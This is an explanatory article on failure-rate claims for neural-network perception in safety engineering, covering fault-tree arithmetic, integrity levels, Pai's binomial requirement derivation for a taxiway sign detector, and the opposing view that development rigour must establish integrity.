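# Failure-rate claims for neural-network perception: fault trees, integrity levels and changing operating conditions

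## How safety engineers put numbers on failures

A failure-rate claim for neural-network perception is a statement of how often a neural network that detects obstacles, signs or people will fail in a way that matters for safety. Engineers routinely make such claims about relays, valves and brakes. They give each part of a system a failure rate, combine the rates into one figure for the whole, and compare that figure with a limit. Aviation, rail and the car industry each have their own version of this procedure, and developers in all three now want to apply it to perception components, which turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings ("track clear", "pedestrian ahead"), in this case using a neural network. Safety engineers disagree about whether such a component can have a failure rate and, if it cannot, what to use instead. The disagreement depends on a few simple tools that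 are older than the networks.

### Tracing a hazard to its causes

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm. For an obstacle detector on a train, the obvious hazard is reporting "no obstacle" when there is one on the track. This doesn't always lead to harm, since the obstacle may be a cardboard box, but it can, so engineers limit how often the state may occur. In rail, this limit is called the tolerable hazard rate and is usually a number per hour. Aviation uses the quantitative safety objective. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes it as an upper limit on the average probability of an adverse event per flight, which engineers usually convert to a figure per flight hour.

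To find out whether a design stays under the limit, an analyst can draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works back to its possible causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961 and a study of faults in a missile launch control system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises analysts to "think myopically", which means looking for the immediate causes first. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. Only after setting out those two possibilities does the analyst look for causes further back, such as a burst main in the next street.

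The hazard at the top of the diagram is called the top event. The causes where the analyst stops are called basic events, and the analyst must assign a number to each. NASA recommends going down to the level with the best failure data, and further if two events might share a cause, such as a power supply. Gates join the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if any of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do.

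### The arithmetic of gates

For an AND gate with inputs A and B, the probability of the output is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where "B given A" means that B happens in a case where A has already happened. If A and B are independent, knowing about A changes nothing about B, and the formula shrinks to P(A) × P(B). For an OR gate it is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When the probabilities are small, the last term is tiny, so analysts commonly drop it. Jahanian shows that the remaining sum can only overestimate the true probability, so the approximation is conservative.

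A hypothetical obstacle detector for trains shows how fault-tree gates work. It has two channels, or complete paths from sensor to output, one starting at a camera and the other at a radar. A small computer merges the two channels and reports an obstacle if either one finds it. All probabilities in the example are for a single obstacle.

```
"No obstacle" reported, obstacle present      OR    0.000012
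 |-- merging computer frozen on "clear"             0.00001
 |-- both channels fail                       AND   0.000002
      |-- camera channel fails                      0.002
      |-- radar channel fails                       0.001
```

If a camera misses one obstacle in 500 and a radar misses one in 1,000, both miss the same obstacle only once in 500,000, provided their failures are independent. This reduction is the reason for using redundant channels. But if the radar fails in one of every ten cases in which the camera has failed, perhaps because both draw power from the same cable, the AND gate yields 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. That is a hundred times more than before, although each channel's own failure rate is unchanged.

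Hardware engineers have long known that several channels can fail for one shared reason, which they call common-cause failure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of slides from an industry group, works through an example of a plant's shut-off system with two valves, either of which is sufficient. It assumes that one in ten valve failures has a cause that disables both valves. By the slides' figures, these shared causes account for about nine tenths of the probability that both valves fail.

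### Images, demands and hours

The probabilities in the invented tree are per demand, a demand being an occasion on which the component must respond correctly. Here that is one encounter with an obstacle. The limit, however, is per hour. The encounter rate connects the two:

hazards per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure per demand.

If the train meets one obstacle in every thousand hours of running, the tree gives a hazard rate of 0.001 × 0.000012, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about one hazard in 80 million hours. This is well below a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour (one in ten million hours). With the shared cable, the probability of the top event rises to 0.00021 per obstacle and the hazard rate to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the design fails. Even without the shared cable, the design would fail on a line with ten times as many obstacles, because the hazard rate depends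 on the railway as well as the detector.

Hardware data usually give a failure rate per hour, which the analyst has to convert into a probability per demand. An unnoticed failure can happen at any time between inspections, so on average the part stays failed for about half the interval before the next inspection finds it. Jahanian takes a sensor with a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and a test every four years, or 35,040 hours. Multiplying the rate by half the interval gives a probability of roughly 0.0009 that the sensor is in a failed state at a random moment. Some basic events have a fixed probability instead of a rate. Analysts often use these for enabling conditions such as darkness, where the probability is the share of the time that it is dark.

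Developers of neural networks count errors in another unit, the single image. Converting images to demands is awkward because a camera takes many pictures of the same obstacle. Pai makes this conversion for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The network looks at twelve images in a row, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. Pai's safety analysis allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. To stay under that limit, the network may miss the sign in up to one image in ten.

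If the twelve images of a sign are treated as independent draws, a per-image error of ten per cent becomes a per-sign error of about 0.005 per cent. But the images are views of the same sign taken moments apart, and if the network missed a dirty sign in either all twelve or none, the per-sign error would still be ten per cent. Pai concedes that the images are not independent, and uses the assumption only to set a requirement, not to prove that a finished network meets it. A safety engineer can learn little from a per-image figure without knowing how the misses cluster.

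### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time, typically because of wear or some physical disturbance. Engineers can't predict when a given relay will fail, but they can count the failures among ten thousand relays and use that count to estimate a yearly failure rate.

A programming error behaves differently. If a braking program miscalculates whenever the speed is exactly zero, it will do so every time, in every copy, from the first day of service. Replacing the computer or adding a second one does not help if the program is the same. Engineers call such a failure systematic, meaning that it was built in during design (or, in a neural network, during training) and recurs whenever the same input or condition recurs. It has no natural rate per hour, because the passage of time does not cause it.

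Conventional practice treats the two kinds differently. Engineers assign failure rates to hardware and enter them in the fault tree. For software, Pai notes that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on a rigorous development process, which aims to find and correct errors before the software flies. The recommended practice for fault trees is to leave out errors in conventional software. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) describes the same convention in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Under that standard, engineers treat software as deterministic, with only systematic errors, which developers reduce to an acceptable level by following the standard's software requirements.

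Under this convention, engineers accept that rigorously developed software still contains some errors, but they don't assign a number to them. They believe that too few errors remain to dominate the result, and that any number would be made up anyway.

Neural networks do not fit this arrangement well. Once trained, a typical perception network gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so its errors are systematic. But these errors are not rare, and a network will get some images wrong even if its developers did everything right. The developers can also measure how many it gets wrong.

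The usual analysis does fit one kind of failure in such a system: random faults in the chip that runs the network, such as a stored bit that flips. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, point out that the advanced chips these networks need are more prone to hardware faults than the older ones in cars. They simulated faults in a network that finds lane markings and traced the effects on the car's path on straight roads, on winding roads and around an obstacle. A fault in some layers of the network could push the car well to the side, while faults in other layers had little effect. Engineers can assign rates to these physical faults, as they do for other hardware, but those rates don't cover cases where the chip works correctly and the network still fails to recognise a person carrying an umbrella.

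### Integrity levels

Safety standards group their requirements for hardware and software into levels. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 for the highest risks. An analyst determines the level from what would happen if the function went wrong, regardless of the technology inside the control system. Braband and Schäbe therefore expect that a driver-assistance system will normally need no SIL if a human can always override it, but that autonomous driving will need one.

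Each level has two bands of permissible failure probabilities, one per demand and one per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains that the first applies to functions that act only when called upon, such as an emergency shut-off, and the second to functions that operate continuously. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs sets the boundary between the two at one demand per year.

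| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The table gives only half of the definition of a SIL. The IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, describes safety integrity as covering both random hardware failures and systematic failures "such as software". Engineers calculate whether the hardware meets the band for its level. For systematic failures, the standard prescribes development measures that grow stricter with the level. A device with excellent hardware but carelessly written software therefore does not have SIL 3, whatever failure rate engineers calculate from its fault tree.

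For road vehicles, the standard ISO 26262 defines its own grades, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which rise from A to D. Here too, numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, and rules for the development process cover the rest.

Aviation separates development rigour from the numerical target more openly. A development assurance level, or DAL, from E up to A, sets only the rigour, and a quantitative safety objective sets the number. Both depend on the severity of a failure's effects, with more severe effects requiring a stricter objective and a higher DAL. Pai gives an objective of at most 10⁻³ per flight hour for effects that regulators class as minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. In conventional systems, only the hardware has to meet the numerical objective. Software has to be developed to the required DAL, a process that suits learned models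 badly because training replaces much of the design that reviewers would otherwise inspect.

### What a perception network gets wrong

An object detector typically takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label ("person", "sign") and a score for how strongly the network's output supports that label. The developer sets a threshold, and the system ignores every box that scores below it. The component can then miss an object that is present, or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not. The miss rate is the share of objects present that the component misses. Machine-learning papers more often give recall, the share that it does report, so the miss rate is one minus recall.

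Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. At a low enough setting, the detector misses almost nothing but reports so many false obstacles that the train cannot run. False alarms can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. The number of misses also depends on how a miss is defined. Pai counts a detection as a hit only if both the box and the label are correct, so a correctly labelled sign with a badly placed box is a miss.

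Any miss rate is calculated over some collection of images, so it depends on where and when they were taken. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. For a car, this might be motorways in daylight without snow. The operational profile also includes how often each of those conditions and inputs occurs in use.

The operational profile can matter as much as the network. A detector might miss 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 11 per cent on rainy nights. If 5 per cent of its encounters fall on rainy nights, its overall miss rate is 1.5 per cent. If a delivery company uses the same car, with the same network, mostly after dark, so that half the encounters fall on rainy nights, the miss rate rises to 6 per cent. Both uses may lie inside the same operational design domain.

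Whichever figure applies, it is far from the limits in the table. A target of one hazard in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. On the invented railway, with one obstacle in a thousand hours, that target allows one miss in 10,000 obstacles. A detector that misses 2 per cent of objects has, on its own, 200 times the allowed miss rate. A car in a town may meet ten pedestrians an hour, so the same target allows one miss in a hundred million encounters, and the same detector has two million times the allowed rate.

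## The view that a network can carry a failure probability

Some safety engineers would include a neural network's error rate in a fault tree, alongside the failure rates of relays and power supplies. They would do this even for a detector that misses two objects in a hundred, which seems far too many for a system limited to one hazard in ten million hours. Unlike conventional software, a network makes enough mistakes for testers to count, and supporters of this view see no reason to discard that information.

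### A share of the budget for random failures

Braband and Schäbe, who work for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, start from fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Training a network is similar but uses a far more flexible curve. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs match the training examples as closely as possible. Like the slope of a fitted line, the result depends on which examples are in the sample. A different sample would have produced slightly different numbers and slightly different mistakes.

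They illustrate what can go wrong with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The usual summary figures, including the best-fitting line, are nearly the same for all four, but only one set is scattered around a straight line. Another follows a curve. In the third, one outlier tilts the line, and in the last, a single distant point determines the slope. A developer who checked only the summary figures would accept the line for all four. An assessor of a learned model therefore has to ask whether the type of model suits the problem, whether the training data resemble real use, how the developer deals with outliers, and what counts as a good fit.

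A mathematical theorem helps with the choice of model by showing that a neural network with enough units in a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The theorem does not show whether a continuous function can separate "person" from "no person" in the images a train or car will encounter, and Braband and Schäbe doubt that anyone can settle this in general. They also warn against simply counting errors, since some matter much more than others.

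Proponents of this view conclude that a learned model will make wrong decisions with some probability. Each safety integrity level has a budget for dangerous random failures, which normally goes to the hardware. They argue that part of this budget should now go to the algorithm.

The general standard, IEC 61508, seems to forbid this, since one of its tables marks artificial intelligence as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe reply that the entry concerns programs that correct faults or rearrange the control system after one, which makes the system's behaviour unpredictable, whereas a network that detects obstacles is doing its normal job. They read the standard as requiring predictable behaviour, and they count a system as statistically predictable if engineers know how often it errs. This is a generous reading. Because the table deals with a different use, it may be a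 poor argument against perception networks, but it can't support them either.

### The budget in a two-class example

Braband and Schäbe work through an example with a single measurement, X. The system must sort objects into "left" and "right". Among left objects, X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m_L and spread σ_L; among right objects, the mean is m_R and the spread σ_R. The system uses a cut-off, z, and calls an object "left" if X is at most z and "right" if it is higher. The probability of calling a left object "right" is then

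α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The probability of calling a right object "left" is

β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R).

Suppose, for example, that on a railway "left" stands for an obstacle and "right" for a clear track. Calling a left object "right" is then dangerous, while the opposite mistake is only a nuisance, so safety depends on α.

At SIL 1, the probability of a dangerous failure may be at most 0.1 per demand. Half of this, 0.05, goes to the hardware and the other half to the algorithm. The algorithm's half has to cover more than α, because in practice nobody knows the true means and spreads. The system learns them from a sample, and the sample may be misleading. The engineer therefore replaces the estimates of m_L and σ_L with pessimistic values, called confidence bounds, and accepts a small probability γ that a bound is still not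 pessimistic enough. There are two such bounds, so the budget is

0.05 = α + 2γ,

which the engineer might fill with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

Suppose that left objects have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the engineer knew these values for certain, an α of 0.025 would put the cut-off at 1.96. If the engineer estimated them from 100 examples, the pessimistic bounds would raise the cut-off to about 2.6. With 10,000 examples, it would be about 2.0. A small sample makes the system less useful, because the higher cut-off makes it call more right objects "left".

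A higher integrity level has the same effect, but more strongly. At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001 per demand, and dividing it in the same proportions leaves an α of 0.000025. Even with perfect knowledge of the left objects, the cut-off is about 4.1. If right objects have a mean of 4 and a spread of 1, the system wrongly calls 2 per cent of them "left" at the SIL 1 cut-off of 1.96, and more than half at the SIL 4 cut-off. A train with such a detector would be safe but would stop for more than half of the clear track.

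Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the engineer knows the shape of both distributions. They then challenge other researchers to train a classifier of any type on a set of points in a plane, each labelled as one of two classes, and to produce a safety argument for a given SIL using only assumptions that others can check in practice. The researchers can decide, to some extent, how many points they receive. If nobody can do this, Braband and Schäbe write, at least some kinds of learning algorithm are unfit for safety-related use. They think a solution needs a model of the process that generates the data.

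Their argument also has a gap. They attribute the errors to "random behavior of the software itself", but a trained network doesn't behave randomly. The random step, drawing the sample, ended before the network went into service. A critic can say that the network's errors are ordinary systematic failures, which IEC 61508 excludes from the random-failure budget.

### Fixed network, varying inputs

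Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, closes this gap by looking for the randomness outside the network. He agrees that a network that has stopped learning is deterministic and that its errors are systematic. But the inputs vary. Signs turn up clean or dirty, in sunshine or drizzle, and each kind of image has its own frequency. Once those frequencies are fixed, the frequency of wrong answers is fixed too. He defines the probability of failure as

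P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) × P(x), summed over every x in X.

Here f is the trained network, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. X is the set of all inputs it may receive, x is one of them, and P(x) is the probability that x is the next input. The term 1_f(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the network gets wrong.

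A hypothetical camera can deliver only four images: a clean sign 90 per cent of the time, a sign in low sun 7 per cent, a dirty sign 2 per cent, and a sign half covered in snow 1 per cent. The network always recognises the first two and always misses the other two. With a miss counted as 1 and a recognition as 0, the weighted sum is 0 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.07 + 1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01, or 0.03. The network does not behave randomly, but anyone who doesn't know which image comes next should give it a 3 per cent probability of failing.

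The formula would also work for conventional software. The braking program with the error at zero speed has a failure probability equal to the share of its calculations that happen at that speed. But a programmer who knows about the error will correct it, and nobody can add up the errors that remain undiscovered. Developers of networks, by contrast, can find hundreds of wrong answers in a test but cannot correct them one by one, so they are left with an error frequency they can measure.

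Nobody can list all the images a camera might take, so engineers have to describe P(x) in some simpler way. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) does so for a network that finds the corners of a runway during landing. Its simulated images depend on the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The angle follows a bell curve around 3 degrees with a spread of 0.5. The distance ranges up to four nautical miles, with short distances more likely because detection matters most near the runway. Under this description, a miss at three nautical miles counts about a ninetieth as much as a miss right at the runway. A different description would give the same network a different failure probability.

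### A quantity that developers already measure

Machine-learning researchers use a closely related quantity, the generalization error. It is the average penalty that a model incurs on inputs from the population it is meant for, including those it has never seen:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)].

Here, y is the correct answer for input x, f(x) is the model's answer, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when y is correct. E is the average over all pairs of inputs and correct answers, weighted by probability.

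The simplest rule is the zero-one loss, which gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average penalty is therefore the probability that the network errs. Pai uses this to prove that, for a model that chooses between two classes, the generalization error under this loss equals the failure probability he has defined. In the example with four images, the average penalty is 0.03.

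This identity lets developers estimate the probability that a safety engineer needs for a basic event. They can run the network on test images it has not seen and count the errors, provided that the images are representative of use. The identity holds only for the zero-one loss. Developers usually train networks with smoother losses, which penalize a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, and the average of such a loss is not a probability.

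According to *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from a helicopter conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance asks developers to connect a model's performance metrics with the safety assessment. The paper proposes a way to do this for models with two classes. Pai expects such a link to become mandatory, and his work has informed a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that is writing guidelines for machine learning in aircraft. As of August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

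### The aircraft emergency braking system

Pai applies his definition to the warning system for No Entry signs. The network searches the images for a sign, and then the confirmation step, a few lines of conventional software, decides whether enough of the images contain one. The network and the confirmation step together form the perception component. If this component confirms a sign, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

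The pilots are expected to see the sign themselves, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. A missing alert therefore counts as a minor failure, with a quantitative safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This lenient objective makes the whole calculation easier. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a related case study, covers several versions of a sign detector with increasing automation. For a version whose output helps to steer an autonomous aircraft, the expected development assurance level is B or A, the two strictest.

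The system has little time to recognise a sign. Pai uses figures from an earlier study of the same system, which assumes a top taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot who needs 3 seconds to react, and a deceleration of at most 6 metres per second squared. The camera must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. By these figures, the aircraft covers 46 metres before the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while braking. This leaves about 19 metres, or just over a second, for twelve images.

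The fault tree has the following structure. Every gate is an OR gate, because the design has a single channel and no backup.

```
Alert malfunctions (missing, or given without cause)      OR
 |-- cockpit warning system indicates wrongly
 |-- other random hardware failures
 |-- braking controller malfunctions                     OR
      |-- perception component malfunctions              OR
           |-- fails to confirm a sign that is there
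           |-- confirms a sign that is not there
```

As usual, the tree omits errors in the conventional software, but Pai deliberately includes the perception component's errors.

The limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs comes from the earlier study. It is a tenth of what the objective of 10⁻³ per hour would allow over the assumed four-hour flight. Pai applies half of that limit, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, to each taxi operation with a sign to detect.

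### From signs to images

Since the confirmation step needs six detections in twelve images, in any order, it fails if the network misses the sign in seven images or more. Pai treats each image as a separate draw with the same miss probability, p. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12.

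Here i is the number of misses. The probability that the network misses the sign in i particular images and finds it in the rest is pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ. C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose the i images.

With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.0000468. The terms for eight to twelve misses add 0.0000034. The total is about 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000, which is a quarter of the limit. The same calculation for other miss rates gives the following results.

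| Images in which the network misses the sign | Probability that the system does not confirm the sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0000005 | one 400th |
| 10% | 0.00005 | one quarter |
| 12.4% | 0.0002 | equal |
| 20% | 0.004 | 20 times |

The system thus just meets its limit with a per-image miss rate of 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. This helps developers, because a recall of 90 per cent is ordinary for a detector and they don't have to build a network that almost never errs.

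The tolerable miss rate depends on how many detections the confirmation step requires. By the same formula, it would fall to about 0.08 with a threshold of seven detections and rise to about 0.17 with a threshold of five. Pai gives a similar range, 0.087 to 0.177, from his graph.

The tolerable miss rate depends little on the limit. If the limit were ten thousand times stricter, at 2 in 100 million, the formula would still allow a miss in about 3 per cent of images. The allowed rate stays this high because the formula treats the images as independent, an assumption that Pai does not allow testers to use when they check the finished component.

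### The requirements that follow

Pai turns these results into requirements at two levels. The perception component must stay below the limit of 2 in 10,000 and follow the six-of-twelve rule. The network must have a generalization error of at most 0.124 and a miss rate in testing of at most 0.1.

The network has two limits because a test can only estimate its true generalization error, and the estimate may be too low. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for some underestimation, and Pai uses half of that gap to calculate how many test images a developer needs.

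He also sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 for the twelve images of a single sign. Under a binomial distribution with a miss rate of 0.1, the network misses 1.2 of the twelve images on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04. Adding the two gives 2.24 images, which is 0.187 of the twelve. It is not obvious how a tester should apply this ratio. Under the same model, a network that just meets the requirement of 0.1 would exceed the ratio for about one sign in nine by missing three or more images, although the system would still confirm almost all of those signs.

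### Corrections to the earlier study

The system and most of its figures come from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They aimed to adapt the usual safety assessment to a network with low integrity and variable performance. Pai keeps their probability limits but disagrees with them in several places.

One disagreement concerns how the fault tree should classify a missing alert. By Pai's account, Dmitriev and colleagues counted only an alert without cause as a malfunction, and treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function, which means that the equipment is not available. But an alert can also be missing while the controller and the warning system are both working, because the network did not recognise the sign. Pai therefore classes a missing alert as a malfunction. An analyst who treats it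 as lost equipment will look for broken parts even though there may be none.

Pai also moves the confirmation step from the braking controller, where Dmitriev and colleagues put it, to the perception component. They described the step as tracking, but Pai points out that it only counts detections. He moves it because it determines how many per-image misses the system can tolerate. A single limit then covers the network and the counting together.

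The numerical disagreement is about the per-image miss rate. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution to derive a limit of 0.19, with a threshold of five detections. That distribution describes counts without an upper limit, such as calls to a switchboard in an hour, so it gives some probability to thirteen misses in twelve images. Pai finds the justification for using it weak, and notes that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge the binomial distribution is more precise. For a miss rate of 0.19 and a threshold of five, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 4 in 10,000 that a sign is not confirmed, twice the allowed probability. A developer who followed the earlier figure could build a network that met its requirement but left the system short of its objective, even if the images really were independent.

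### A performance shortfall among the hardware failures

Pai includes the network's errors as basic events, openly departing from the recommended practice of reserving these for hardware. He mainly argues that the arithmetic of a fault tree needs probabilities, and that the calculation at an OR gate is the same whether a probability comes from worn contacts or from images that a network gets wrong. He has defined such a probability for the network, so he sees no reason to leave it out.

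A fault tree can also represent the confirmation step with a voting gate, whose output occurs if at least a set number of its inputs occur. An analyst can treat a miss in each of the twelve images as a basic event with probability p, and join these events with a gate that needs seven misses. The binomial formula then gives the probability of the gate's output.

A fault tree that left out the network's errors would also be misleading, because it would show the probability of a missing alert due to hardware but omit what is probably the most common cause. Analysts who leave out conventional software assume that few errors remain in it, but no one believes this of a network that misses one image in ten.

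Pai also argues that treating the network's errors as random is reasonable for setting requirements, because random behaviour lies between the best case of a network that is always right and the worst case of one that is always wrong. This is weak support, because almost any network lies between those extremes, including many that would exceed the limit. His stronger point is that he uses the fault tree to set requirements, not to show that a network meets them. Testers still have to show that the component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, however its errors arise.

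The single-channel design also makes the example's requirements on the network stricter. With a second, different channel, the tree would contain an AND gate, and the safety engineer could allow the network a higher failure probability. Pai considers his requirements conservative for this reason.

### What the example leaves out

To simplify the example, Pai assumes that the camera works and stays firmly mounted, that no images are corrupted on the way to the network, and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. He also treats p as constant, which holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same.

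Pai leaves out robustness, which is how well the network copes with disturbed or abnormal images, such as very noisy ones. Machine-learning researchers usually measure this separately from the generalization error. He would prefer to include it, arguing that when a network fails on abnormal images, the cause is usually that the developers defined the operating conditions too narrowly. He proposes dividing the generalization error into two parts, one for failures due to poor robustness and one for the rest, with the total still limited to 0.124. For instance, if abnormal images accounted for 0.03, 0.094 would remain for all other misses. He leaves the method for measuring the two parts to future work.

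The most serious omission is false alarms. The fault tree includes them, but the calculation covers only taxi operations with a sign to detect, so it counts every detection as correct. The formula therefore does not penalise a low threshold for confirming a sign. If one detection in twelve images were enough, the network could miss the sign in 49 per cent of images and the system would still meet its limit. The system would also alert the crew whenever the network mistook something else for a sign in a single image. Pai concedes that leaving out false alarms makes his requirements too optimistic, and suggests replacing the binomial distribution with one that allows more than two outcomes per image.

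## The view that development rigour, not a rate, must establish integrity

Other safety engineers reject the first step of Pai's calculation. They class a trained network's errors as systematic and want to control them in the usual way, by specifying, building and checking the product more rigorously when the danger is greater. In their view, frequent errors are no reason to exempt a product from this process.

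The definitions in the standards support this view. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, takes its definition of a systematic failure from IEC 61508. Such a failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or similar factors. A network's failure to detect people carrying umbrellas fits this definition, because the developer has to change the network to fix it, usually by retraining it on more examples of people with umbrellas.

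Pai treats the inputs as the source of randomness, but his opponents can reply that the resulting failure probability then depends on the weather and traffic as much as on the network. If it rains twice as often, the probability rises, although the defect is the same.

Engineers also have a precedent for dealing with errors they can't count. According to TR 5469, functional safety was about random hardware failures before programmable electronics. As engineers moved safety functions into software, their attention shifted to mistakes in design and development, and they now have a large body of methods for avoiding these. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that the traditional safety argument needs a precise specification, evidence that the system meets it, and evidence that engineers have analysed all the hazards. The paper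 is mainly about generative AI, but even a pedestrian detector lacks a precise specification.

### What normally earns a level

The integrity level a perception function needs depends only on the consequences of a failure, so deciding on it is no harder than usual. The developer's difficulty is in showing that the function has reached that level.

For software, the evidence of integrity mostly concerns how the developers worked. They need complete requirements, a link from each requirement to the code, reviews, tests that exercise the whole program, and control over later changes. *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions* (Si, Krini and colleagues) describes the car industry's usual process, the V-model, in which developers split a function into smaller and smaller specifications and develop it under those. People can inspect that whole process,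 but they can't read a neural network's route from image to answer, which is a statistical approximation.

The first difficulty is writing the requirements, because an engineer can specify a brake controller for every combination of pedal position and speed, but nobody can specify which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at the supplier Bosch, uses a road junction to show how far a specification can go. The example begins with lanes, signs and road users, then adds lighting, weather, colours and textures. More detail can always be added, but at the level of pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The paper concludes that the operational design domain can only be a coarse description, and that developers should use it to plan where and when to record data, then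 rely on the recordings for the details it leaves out.

The training data thus partly serve as a specification. A reviewer can check whether the data include wheelchair users at night, but not whether they include everything that matters, because there is no complete list to compare them with.

Traceability depends on the same missing list. In conventional software, an auditor can ask which requirement a line of code serves, and a line that serves none is suspicious. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the planned aviation standard, describes how the machine develops a low-level design during training that engineers can't trace directly to functional needs. A network may contain 20 million internal numbers, or weights, and none of them is there because of the requirement to detect children. The developer can link that requirement to pictures of children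 in the training data and to test results for children, but can't show the steps in between.

Review is less effective for a related reason. Reviewers find mistakes in conventional software by reading its code. They can still read the parts of a learned system that people write, including the program that trains the network and the instructions for labelling images. Such reviews are useful, since a script that swaps the red and blue colour channels can ruin a detector. But reviewers cannot tell from the network's weights that it will miss, for example, umbrellas.

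Structural test coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. At the stricter levels, testers typically have to reach every branch, meaning every point where the program does one thing if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. For the braking program that fails at zero speed, they would have to test any branch that deals with a stationary car. A typical network, however, runs through the same long series of multiplications and additions for every image, so a tester may exercise nearly all of the code with one photograph of an empty road and learn almost nothing.

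Testers could count something else, such as the patterns of units in the network that respond to images. In many networks, a unit is either active or inactive for a given input. But even 300 such units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Perception networks have far more units than that.

Change control assumes that engineers can tell what a change affects. If a programmer corrects the calculation for zero speed, colleagues can work out which other functions use the result and retest them. Retraining a network to recognise umbrellas may alter all of its weights. Suppose the old version missed 40 of 1,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 36, only 20 of whom the old one also missed. The new version misses slightly fewer people overall, but 16 of them are people the old one found. Developers therefore have to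 repeat all the tests after every retraining.

A network that continues to learn in service is even harder to control, because its behaviour moves away from what testers examined. TR 5469 warns that this undermines verification, and the draft aviation standard excludes such networks.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and its part on software gives developers of perception networks little guidance. Braband and Schäbe read its "not recommended" entry for artificial intelligence as a rule about fault correction, not perception. The wording supports this reading, since the entry is labelled in full "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" and the next entry, on dynamic reconfiguration, has the same grade.

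The explanation in another part of the standard, which they reproduce, also favours their reading. It describes artificial intelligence as an aid to fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, with rules that developers might derive "directly from the specifications" and check against them. This sounds like a program made of explicit rules. A trained detector has no such rules, and no complete specification to derive them from.

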